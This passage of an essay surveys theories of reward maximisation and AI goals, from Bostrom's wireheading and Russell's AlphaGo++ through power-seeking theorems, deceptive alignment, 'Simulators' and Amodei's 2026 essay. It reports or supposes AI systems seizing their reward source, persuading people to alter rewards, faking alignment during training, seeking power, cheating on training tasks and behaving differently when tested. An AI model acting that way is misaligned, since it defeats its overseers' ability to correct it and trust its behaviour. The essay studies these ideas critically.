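Suppose a reward-maximising agent expects to win half of its remaining 100 backgammon games, at one point each, so playing on is worth 50 points. It also estimates a 10% chance of taking over the computer that issues its rewards, which would let it collect a point at each of 10,000 steps. If the attempt fails, it gets nothing. The attempt is worth 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 points, so the agent would try it. Bostrom called this outcome wireheading and expected it in any RL agent that understood the world well enough to find the option.

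The conclusion follows for a system that works by this rule, but TD-Gammon and DQN do not. By writing "insofar", Bostrom leaves open whether training on reward would turn a more capable network into his ideal agent.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) begins with a question he thought AI's leaders should answer: "What if you succeed?" Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued the book partly as proof that top scientists took the question seriously, since Russell had co-written the field's leading textbook. Russell also discussed DeepMind's agents, which were famous by then. He was impressed that DQN had learned dozens of games without any built-in idea of time, objects or motion, and remarked that a baby who did this on its first day would alarm us. But he warned that such games have simple rules, short time horizons and relatively few possible states, and that standard methods would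 fail without these advantages.

Russell mainly criticised what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. His objection to the standard model does not depend on agents having been trained on games.

Russell used AlphaGo for a thought experiment about wireheading. The real program represents nothing beyond the Go board and has no curiosity. Russell imagined AlphaGo++, which he specified as a maximiser of its reward signal and made curious about where its opponent's moves come from. In his scenario, it works out that it runs on a computer and that people exist, learns to communicate with them through patterns of stones, and persuades them to change its reward signal so that it always receives +1.

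In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Stuart Russell said he was most amazed that AlphaGo still plays at a professional level when it looks only at the positions its legal moves lead to and searches no further. Much of its strength therefore comes from learned judgement of positions rather than planning, so even in Go a high level of play is weak evidence of extensive look-ahead.

### "Reward is enough"

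Four DeepMind researchers gave game agents a larger role. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can express a wide variety of goals as rewards.
2. In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to collect a lot of reward.
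3. Behaviour that maximises reward there must therefore show those abilities.
4. A powerful enough agent that learns by trial and error will, in practice, find such behaviour.
5. Such an agent could therefore become generally intelligent.

A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. It doesn't need a separate goal for vision, memory or social skill. The original reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express every goal, whereas "Reward is enough" is about the abilities that pursuing even one goal might produce.

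Silver and colleagues use AlphaZero as their main example. Earlier Go researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result of each game and learned all three skills together. Silver and colleagues add that Atari agents learned aspects of object recognition, navigation and motor control. They call these results "some practical evidence", but acknowledge that games are far narrower than the environments animals face.

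Some Atari results also count against the theory. In Pong, agents earned high reward by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. A high score guarantees the expected ability only if every shortcut lowers the score. Montezuma's Revenge does require careful navigation, but DQN never found a reward from which to learn it. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful agents would succeed in practice, but they do not guarantee how quickly an agent would learn.

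"Reward is Enough" (2021) argues that learning from human data may not be enough by itself, because imitation may be limited to what people already do. For example, a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can test its ideas and correct its most urgent mistakes.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, and that maximising one carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They preferred to keep objectives separate. Silver and colleagues had already noted that one reward can combine objectives with different weights. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel and loses 50 for each injury it causes. A policy that delivers 100 more parcels and causes one more injury then scores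 50 points higher. A penalty above 100 points would reverse the ranking, but somebody has to choose the penalty before seeing which policies it favours. Separate objectives would let people weigh parcels against injuries after seeing the results of each policy.

Silver and colleagues deliberately say little about what happens inside the agent, and their hypothesis could be true even if the trained system never represents reward. But they expect simple rewards to lead to far-reaching behaviour. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might learn to quarry stone, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Omohundro and Bostrom had used similar reasoning to explain why an AI with a harmless goal might seek resources. Silver and colleagues use the example to show how intelligence could arise, and do not discuss the danger.

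### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and four co-authors looked for a mathematical version of the claim that most goals lead to the same intermediate behaviour. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), they define the power of a situation by how much return an agent could obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. Leaving out a correction for the present reward and a scaling factor, the definition is

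POWER(s) = E_R[ V*_R(s) ]

where R is a reward function drawn at random and V*_R(s) is the highest expected return that any policy could achieve from situation s under R.

Suppose an agent can go left to a dead end, A, or right to a junction from which it can choose B, C or D. It cares only about where it ends up. If the four places have independent random values between 0 and 1, A is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of B, C and D is worth 0.75. The junction has more power than the dead end, because an agent there can still choose.

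The result does not depend on that particular distribution. Any four different values, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. A gets the highest value in six of them, so going left is optimal in six cases and going right in eighteen. Turner and his co-authors proved that the same kind of counting argument applies to many larger environments. If one choice leads to everything another offers, or an equivalent copy of it, plus more, then keeping the larger set of options is optimal for most reward functions.

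"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021) illustrates its argument with Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends, while staying alive keeps many later situations within reach. For most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes, the best policy does not let a ghost catch the player immediately. This may not hold for the game's actual scoring system.

The theorem is about optimal policies, which trained agents seldom have in a game as complicated as Pac-Man. It also counts reward functions equally, whereas designers choose theirs for a purpose. If a designer gives A a value of 10 and everywhere else 0, the optimal agent goes left, even if most other reward functions would make going right optimal. A policy can also keep options open without representing them, so a simple table of moves that happened to be optimal would count as power-seeking under the definition. Avoiding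 a ghost is also very different from taking power from people, which would require an environment where that is possible and helps the agent.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality in 2022. They considered decision-making procedures that people can redirect to different outcomes by changing a setting such as the reward. If more outcomes lie in one direction, most settings will send the system that way, even if it does not act optimally. They discussed Montezuma's Revenge, where most of what an agent can reach lies outside the first room. An agent that explores well enough will therefore leave that room under most rewards. DQN hardly ever left the room, so it could not be redirected in this way. Ngo and colleagues also cite work by Krakovna and Kramár that extends the results to agents with learned goals. These extensions bring the theorem closer to real training,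 but they do not show which goals a particular training process produces.

### Learned systems that search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if training produced a network that had learned to search on its own, whereas Samuel, and later the designers of AlphaGo and MuZero, built search into their programs. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser and its goal the mesa-objective. The algorithm that trains it is the base optimiser, which has its own objective, such as raising the expected return.

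"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) predicted that learned search would be most likely where tasks vary a great deal. A network of limited size cannot store a good reflex for every maze, but it might have room for one procedure that finds a way through any maze. In a game that hardly changes, such as Pong, reflexes take less computation than search. This fits the contrast between Pong and Sokoban, since researchers later found internal plans in networks trained to play Sokoban.

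The mesa-objective could differ from the training objective, because training selects on behaviour and many goals can produce the same behaviour. Ngo and colleagues describe a game in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so another key was always useful. When the test had more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. It treated collecting keys, which had been a means of earning reward, as though it were the aim.

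The most serious case in the 2019 paper is deceptive alignment, in which a system has a different goal from the one its trainers want but behaves as they want so that they do not change that goal. In an invented example, a system can gain 1 unit by its own standards in every episode, and it expects 100 episodes of training followed by 10,000 of use. If it pursues its goal from the start, training changes the goal after the first episode, so it gains about 1 unit. If it earns reward during training and waits until it is in use to pursue its goal, it gains 10,000.

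A system needs three things to reason this way: a goal that extends beyond the current episode, knowledge that training can change that goal, and a way to tell when training has ended. A standard Atari agent receives only a few frames of its game as input, so it has no evident way to know about its training. For such systems, the case for deceptive alignment rests on arguments about future capabilities rather than on observed play.

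Ngo and colleagues define goal pursuit in a way that does not require explicit search. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it represents outcomes it could influence, represents predictions of which plans would lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to the outcomes it favours. Part of their evidence comes from game agents. An agent that played Capture the Flag had individual units that responded when somebody took its flag or when a teammate held one. Other researchers found that AlphaZero had learned human chess concepts, including king safety. These findings concern only one part of the definition, the representation of outcomes. Ngo and colleagues also cite work on learned planning in simpler tasks, but call the extent to which existing policies plan in this way an important open question.

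### AI as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that advanced AI would be a rational agent that acts to maximise utility. He wrote that studies of superintelligence had typically made this assumption, and that the abstraction began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed thinking of advanced AI instead as a collection of services, each with a limited task and limited resources. For example, one system might translate documents, another might design circuits and a third might check the designs.

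On this view, AI could speed up its own development without any single system having the goal of improving itself. Some services would propose new algorithms and others would test them, while people decided which to use. A translation service might be far better than any human translator and still have no goals beyond delivering the translation. DQN's 49 separate networks, each trained on one game, fit this view quite well.

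Drexler did not deny that people could build general agents with long-term goals, but he claimed they would not need such agents to get the benefits of very capable AI. The best reply is that people may want to build them anyway. Someone who wanted to run a company with AI services would have to divide the work among them and combine the results, and would save effort by handing the whole job to an agent. Ngo and colleagues argue that planning towards goals is a powerful way to accomplish many tasks, especially long ones, so developers will increasingly build systems that can do it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about effort and incentives, which benchmarks with one clear score and a fixed episode do not measure.

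### Does consistency imply having a goal?

Omohundro argued that we should expect AI agents to be utility maximisers because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any item for one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It ends up with A again and three dollars less. So-called coherence theorems generalise examples like this. Under certain assumptions, an agent whose choices meet consistency conditions acts as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function.

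Rohin Shah, who also co-wrote the paper on power and options, replied in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that acting "as though" maximising utility is too weak a condition. For any policy π, we can define a utility function over complete histories:

u(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one π would take, and 0 otherwise

If utility may depend on anything in an agent's history, every policy perfectly maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to a lifetime of twitching, and a Pong policy that only copies the opponent's paddle maximises one that assigns 1 to copying. Consistency therefore rules out no behaviour, and is not by itself a reason to expect an agent to seek resources or resist being switched off.

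Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) is probably the best answer. Grace accepted that consistency does not guarantee goals, but argued that it can strengthen goals an agent already partly has. A trading program that has the goal of making money, but keeps paying to make trades that return it to where it started, is failing at its own goal. If it can detect this and change itself, it has a reason to become more consistent about money, and so to act more like a money maximiser.

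Her reply assumes a system that already cares about outcomes and can revise how it chooses. The twitching robot is not such a system, and nobody has shown that the paddle reflex is. Shah thought there could be other reasons to expect goal-directed AI. For example, people might choose to build it because they have goals of their own, which is a claim about what developers will do rather than a theorem about rational agents.

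### Reward as a cause rather than an aim

Turner's criticism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) concerns Bostrom's statement that an RL agent's goal is to maximise future reward. Turner argued that reward is better understood as something that shapes the system. In the simplest methods that adjust a policy directly, the change after an action is

Δθ = α G ∇_θ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, α for a small number that sets the size of the change, and G for the return that followed the action. The last term is the direction in weight space that makes action *a* more probable in situation *s*. A positive return therefore makes the actions that preceded it, and the calculations inside the network that produced them, more likely. The formula itself does not insert the idea of reward into the network.

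Only actions that the agent has tried enter this calculation. Suppose a cleaning robot could earn a million points by tampering with its reward counter, but never does so during training. Those points then have no effect on its weights. A robot that learned to clean might later understand that tampering would produce a huge reward and still have no interest in it. It might even avoid tampering, because the resulting updates could make it stop caring about clean floors. Turner compared this to a person who avoids an addictive drug despite knowing how pleasant it would be.

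The CoinRun agent ran past a coin it could easily have collected, which is consistent with his view. Reward had shaped its behaviour, but the agent was not aiming at the event that produced reward. This is weaker evidence that a more knowledgeable system would behave the same way, because the CoinRun agent could not learn what reward was.

Ngo and colleagues give reasons why a more knowledgeable system might pursue reward itself. They expect policies to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward, and no goal does so more reliably than getting a high recorded reward. A system that knows how its training works could form this goal without first finding the reward counter by chance, especially if reasoning about its supervisors had often earned it reward. The system's design also matters, since Turner's argument does not cover programs such as MuZero, which search for actions with high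 predicted reward.

Turner's argument therefore undermines the inference that a system wants reward if people trained it on reward, but it does not rule out that some systems will come to want it.

### Which goals can a reward express?

Game researchers rarely have to ask whether a reward can express what they want, because the game supplies a score. For other tasks, somebody has to write the reward. The usual mathematics requires a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action and sometimes the next situation, not on what happened earlier.

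David Abel and six co-authors proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no Markov reward function can express some tasks. They showed that such tasks exist for each of three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of complete courses of events. They also gave efficient methods for finding a suitable reward function when one exists. Two of the co-authors, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, had also co-written "Reward is enough".

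In one small example, an agent moves back and forth between two rooms and turns either left or right in each. We want it to turn the same way in both rooms, but either direction is acceptable.

| Turn in room 1 | Turn in room 2 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes |
| Right | Right | Yes |
| Left | Right | No |
| Right | Left | No |

Left–left can earn more than left–right only if turning left in room 2 earns more than turning right there, and right–right can earn more than right–left only if turning right in room 2 earns more than turning left. These conditions contradict each other, so no Markov reward gives both acceptable policies more reward than both unacceptable ones.

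The problem goes away if the agent's situation includes its previous turn, because the reward can then depend on whether the two turns match. The theorem applies to a fixed description of the environment, and a more detailed description can sometimes avoid the problem. The theorem still matters in practice because a designer may not know in advance which parts of the past to include.

Michael Bowling and three co-authors, including Abel, asked exactly when the reward hypothesis holds in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). They interpreted a goal as a set of preferences over possible outcomes, and required a reward to rank agents in the same order as those preferences do. On that interpretation, a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

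- **Completeness:** for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which option is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
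- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting off any two futures by the same step shrinks the difference between them by the same factor, γ.

The first four are the standard conditions for expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The last connects them to discounted rewards.

People's preferences often break these conditions. In a well-known example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is the value of each amount and nothing is worth 0, the first choice requires 0.11 u($1 million) to be larger than 0.10 u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. No reward function that gives each amount a fixed value can therefore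 reproduce both choices.

One response is that such preferences are mistakes, and a well-designed AI should not copy them. This is reasonable if people would change their minds after seeing the calculation, but less convincing if they would still pay to avoid the risk. Bowling and his co-authors identify what a designer accepts by writing a reward, but their result does not settle which preferences a designer ought to have.

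### Three dogmas

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argued in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that RL was a good foundation for a science of intelligent agents, but that researchers should reconsider three habits of thought.

"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" (2024) counts the reward hypothesis as one of the three, but concedes that it hardly deserves the name, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it has led to many useful results. The paper recommends keeping rewards while staying open to other ways of describing goals. Its main concern is completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. A designer who writes a reward has to put happiness and justice on one scale, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, even if they have no common measure.

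Abel and colleagues also criticised the habit of treating learning as the search for a solution, and named Atari among their examples. In the usual Atari experiment, researchers train an agent until it plays well, then stop and record its score. Abel and colleagues wanted more work on agents that never stop learning. This would require new measures of success, because there may be no best policy for such an agent to reach.

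Finally, Abel and colleagues complained that RL researchers study environments much more carefully than agents. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but no equivalent model of an agent. The environment model, called the Markov decision process, specifies the situations, actions and rewards, and how each situation leads to the next. Q-learning is a method an agent might use, not a definition of an agent. Abel and colleagues noted that researchers struggle even to define the difference between agents that use a model of the world and agents that do not. They called for a standard model of an agent, and for axioms that would let researchers prove general facts about agents as they already do about environments.

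## Language models and the dispute over single-goal AI (from 2020)

Most theorists who argued about reward and goals expected advanced AI to come from agents that learn by acting, but the first systems with broad abilities learned by predicting text. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could answer questions, write stories and produce simple code without being trained separately for each task. It had no score to maximise.

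### Learning by prediction

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. They split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token that comes next, and the sum covers every position in the text. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Learning which words often go together lowers the loss at first. Lowering it further across millions of documents is easier for a model that can recall facts, follow arguments and predict what a character in a story will do.

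DeepMind had used the same kind of training in games. AlphaGo's first network and AlphaStar both began by predicting the moves of human players. Such training does not favour winning, so if amateurs usually blunder in a position, the best predictor gives the blunder a high probability.

Pretraining also doesn't score predictions by their consequences. An Atari agent's action changes what happens next in the game, and training credits the action with the rewards that follow. In pretraining, the text is fixed in advance. The model's prediction at position 50 doesn't change the token at position 51, so the model gets no credit for making later text easier to predict.

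Shortly after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that the model did not look much like an agent and seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

### "Simulators"

The essay "Simulators" developed this idea at length. Janus, a pseudonymous writer who was working at the AI safety company Conjecture at the time, published it in September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

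Janus gave three reasons why theorists had concentrated on agents: there were abstract arguments that agents are dangerous, people would want to build agents because they would be useful, and in the 2010s RL had seemed to be the way to general AI. The last reason is direct testimony that RL research made an older expectation more believable, but it is one writer's view. Janus also wrote that RL "creates agents", which is more than the game results establish, since RL in Pong can produce little more than a reflex.

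The essay distinguishes a language model from the characters in the text it produces. The model is a simulator, a general rule for continuing text, and each character is a simulacrum. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which determine how a person moves but do not share that person's aims. A model might write a plan for getting past the border guards if it is given the opening of a story about a smuggler, and a plan for catching the smuggler if the story is about the guards. Both characters can appear in one scene, and either can disappear when the scene changes.

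Janus drew from this a version of Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and goals can combine freely. In this version, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. A better predictor does not necessarily produce more single-minded characters, because much of what people do is inconsistent or mistaken and the model has to predict that too.

Some readers preferred to think of a language model as an agent whose only goal is to predict text well. Omohundro's reasoning implies that such an agent would try to make its text more predictable, improve itself and avoid being switched off. Janus replied that pretraining does not encourage these behaviours, because the model never produces text during this training and is never affected by the results. Turner made a similar argument about reward in the same year, that the quantity used to shape a system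 need not become the system's goal.

Language models can be dangerous even if the simulator account is right. If somebody connects a model to a computer and asks for a determined criminal's next action, it makes little practical difference whether the criminal is a character or the model itself. Imitating people also does not limit a model to human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI since the early 2000s, has pointed out that text can be harder to predict than to write. Somebody can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by choosing the two primes first and multiplying them, but a model that predicts the text from left to right has to factor 8,633.

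Another objection is that the account explains too little. If a model makes a strange remark, saying that it was simulating somebody who would make that remark adds little. Janus also based the essay on models that had only been pretrained. Developers now further train models with human feedback and with rewards for verifiably correct answers, and this changes which characters appear and how stable they are.

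### Were the game years a mistake?

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the turn to RL on Atari games after 2013 had been "a misstep", which OpenAI had also made. He said he had always doubted that games would lead to general AI. He wanted something more like an accountant, which could do useful work in the real world.

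Karpathy's own project at OpenAI, part of a programme called Universe, trained agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks it also came far too early. An agent that types and clicks at random almost never completes a task, so it gets too little reward to learn from. It also lacks what he calls the power of representation, which a network gets from pretraining. Today, developers start with a language model when they train agents to use computers.

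Suppose a task takes five correct clicks, each with 200 possible places to click. Random clicking succeeds about once in 320 billion attempts. A pretrained model that can read the page and picks the right place half the time succeeds about once in 32 attempts, which is frequent enough for RL to improve it.

Results from the harder games support Karpathy's reason. DQN never found a reward in Montezuma's Revenge, and without human games to learn from, AlphaStar's agents played worse than the easiest built-in opponent. AlphaGo Zero did learn without human data, but self-play gave it a clear result at the end of every game.

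Patel raised the opposing view of Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis. Sutton's argument is that animals make sense of the world without first reading millions of documents, so perhaps an AI could too. Karpathy answered that animals do not start from scratch either. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, because evolution has already supplied most of the ability. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody knows how to repeat. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining supplies both, since a model also learns general procedures such as picking up a pattern from a few examples. He would like to remove some of the knowledge, because he thinks models rely on it too much.

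The case for research on games is that it supplied methods and people for later work on language models. Christiano and colleagues first tested learning from human comparisons at scale on Atari games and simulated robots, and developers later used it to turn language models into assistants. PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agent, became a common choice for this training. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both the paper on human comparisons and OpenAI's account of the boat that went in circles, later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

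These two views conflict less than they seem to. Karpathy objects that researchers tried to build complete agents before they had networks that understood anything. He can be right about that even if the methods proved valuable once such networks existed. It is harder to tell whether researchers would have found the same methods as quickly without games, which provided inexpensive experiments and a clear score.

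### Amodei's case against a single goal

In January 2026 Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay on the risks of powerful AI. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered the essay a must-read, but more for its remedies than its warnings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that training can give AI models incentives to seek power, but he objects to treating this as proof of what a trained model will do, because in his experience it is very hard to predict how training will generalise. The argument he rejects starts from a model trained in many environments to achieve many different goals. Because gaining power helps with most of those goals, the model learns either to want power or to reason in ways that regularly lead it to seek power. It then does the same in the real world, at people's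 expense.

Amodei thinks the argument assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which chooses whatever actions best achieve that goal. According to him, Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated than this. Pretraining gives a model a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, and later training mostly selects among them instead of installing a new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

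Amodei gives an example from an experiment in Anthropic's own training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. According to Amodei, it had concluded that it was a bad person and acted accordingly. The problem went away when the researchers changed the instructions to invite cheating, describing it as a way to learn about flaws in the tasks.

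This result is hard to explain if training only teaches a model to want more reward, because cheating earned the same reward under both instructions. It fits the persona account well. It also fits a less psychological explanation, in which cheating strengthens a general tendency to break rules only when it goes against instructions.

In a footnote, Amodei mentions a hypothesis, close to the one in "Simulators", that the mechanisms that drive Claude may have developed in pretraining to predict what characters would do, for instance in a novel. The constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why, would then work as a description of the character to play. If so, researchers should be able to find something like psychological traits inside the network, and Amodei reports that Anthropic is working on ways to test this.

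Amodei still considers catastrophe a real risk, though he thinks it is not inevitable and that theory alone does not show it to be probable. Training produces many strange behaviours, and he expects a few of them to be persistent, coherent and destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral idea to an extreme, or decide that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. A model could also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without having calculated that power would serve some further goal.

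### Yudkowsky's answer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that Amodei had misunderstood the original argument. It quoted a passage by Yudkowsky about the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI has only one goal to make the example easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would lead to the same result. The thought experiment dates from 2003, ten years before the first DQN. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* reproduces the exchange.

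Suppose an AI values each paperclip at 2 and each staple at 3, and can make either from a gram of wire. With 1,000 grams, it can achieve a total value of at most 3,000, by making only staples. With 2,000 grams, it can achieve 6,000. If it cared less about each extra staple as the pile grew, it would make some paperclips too, but more wire would still be better. Adding further goals does not remove the reason to acquire more resources. Yudkowsky thinks what matters is that none of the AI's many goals is a future full of happy beings who care about one another.

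Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes little difference to this argument. But Amodei also questioned whether the AI would choose its actions by calculating their results, and the paperclip example assumes that it would, however many goals it has. A programming assistant that searched for whatever would make the software most likely to get finished might notice that controlling the world's computers would help. An assistant whose training had only given it good habits for writing code might understand this argument and still carry on writing code. The two would be hard to tell apart on ordinary tasks.

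Mowshowitz thinks that the second kind of AI would not stay that way. He argues that power is useful for almost any purpose, especially if an AI is unsure of its ultimate goal, and that an AI guided by virtues or rules would often decide to seek power too. He sees the psychological complexity of current models as a way of coping with their limitations, so he expects it to fade as they improve. This is possible, but his evidence is an analogy with people who become highly skilled at something, and such people do not usually become single-minded about everything else. There is also a commercial argument that if AIs that calculate consequences get better results, somebody will probably build them even if today's methods do not produce them.

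Amodei asks the pessimists to prove that disaster will happen. Harlan Stewart, whose response Mowshowitz also quotes, argued that the companies should instead have to show that it won't. This is a fair point about how to act under uncertainty, but it is not evidence that AI will be single-minded.

In *If AIs are trained on human data*, an online supplement to their book on superhuman AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that such training does make an AI more likely to value what people value, "but this doesn't help much". They compare this to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, particularly if somebody corrects their spelling, but will still fail. Learning from human writing may likewise bring an AI's values closer to ours without bringing them close enough.

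The analogy depends on the assumption that an AI's values come together almost at random. Monkeys type one letter at a time with no idea of Shakespeare, but a language model has learned whole patterns of human conduct, including what kindness usually involves. If later training can reliably select one of these patterns, the chance of success could be quite high. If it only produces a loose imitation that breaks down in unfamiliar situations, Yudkowsky and Soares have a much stronger case. Experiments on current models can give some idea of which is closer to the truth.

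### Measuring how hard a model tries

A low task score doesn't show whether a model lacks the necessary abilities or has them but doesn't fully use them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, separates the two by defining goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities. The researchers compared what models achieved on four main tasks with what their abilities should have allowed.

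In a simplified example with invented figures, a model must collect information and then act on it. Random choices succeed 20% of the time. Separate tests of the model's skills suggest that it should succeed 80% of the time if it used them fully, but it succeeds 50% of the time. It has covered 30 of the 60 percentage points between random choice and full use of its skills, so its goal-directedness on this scale is 50%. A weaker model that could succeed at most 50% of the time, and did, would score 100%.

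Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested were not fully goal-directed, which counts against describing those models as maximisers, even of the goals in their instructions. This is not necessarily a fault, because many ethical principles require an agent to avoid some effective ways of reaching a goal. The results may not apply to newer models, because the models tested date from early 2025 or before and developers have since trained their successors to work on much longer tasks. The results also do not show whether a model has any goals of its own, because the researchers supplied the goals.

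### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model did pursue a wrong goal, its mistakes should point in the same direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses this idea to distinguish two ways in which AI might fail. When researchers run a model repeatedly on the same problem, they can divide its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance error-incoherence. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers four times:

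| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10, 12, 12, 14 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 33% |

The first pattern is what one would expect from a system that consistently pursues the wrong objective. The second is closer to an industrial accident, which nobody and nothing intends. The paper takes its name from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggested that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. In an artificial environment built to test the pattern, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger.

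That seems to contradict Amodei, who writes that models become more coherent over long periods as their abilities improve. Both can be right, because error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 2, total error drops from 12 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 67%. The model has become more reliable, though its remaining mistakes are less consistent.

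Low variance does not prove that a model has a goal, either. A model may always give the same wrong date for a battle without trying to achieve anything. The measure is therefore more useful for casting doubt on the idea that a hidden goal caused a particular set of failures than for confirming it.

Good behaviour in a model is also hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with the wrong objectives might appear helpful because helping is useful to it. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it no longer believed it was being tested, its behaviour got worse.

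### Does a trained character carry over?

Amodei is fairly optimistic that training a model's character "generalizes well" to new situations. Claude's constitution therefore explains principles and values instead of listing things to do and avoid, since no list could cover every subject people discuss with Claude. Amodei adds that nobody can be sure the training will keep working, because models can behave very differently in different circumstances, and more capable models may encounter situations that expose new problems.

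The experiment in which Claude cheated supports part of his claim. Cheating on training tasks changed how Claude behaved elsewhere, so the effects of training can spread well beyond the tasks a model practises. But the behaviour that spread in that case was bad, and good behaviour may not spread as reliably.

Researchers could get better evidence by training two copies of a model, one to advise people who face ethical dilemmas and the other on dilemmas where the model itself could gain by misbehaving. They would then test both copies with new temptations in unfamiliar settings. If the first copy behaved well, although it had only practised giving advice, that would suggest that training can select a character. If the second behaved well only in cases like those it had practised, it would have learned little more than how to pass that kind of test.

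The result could also be mixed, with a model improving in one setting and staying the same in another. A person who became more honest would probably be more honest both at home and at work, so a mixed result would mean that the model's character was less unified than the word "persona" implies. Such a model would not resemble a paperclip maximiser, but its developers could not safely assume that it would show users the same character it showed in testing.

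## Training language models on rewards (from 2022)

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers turned such models into assistants with methods that researchers had already tried on games. Bista's textbook treats reinforcement learning for games and for language models as one subject, moving from DQN and PPO to human feedback and reasoning models.

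### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts the method that Christiano and colleagues tried on Atari. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in three stages:

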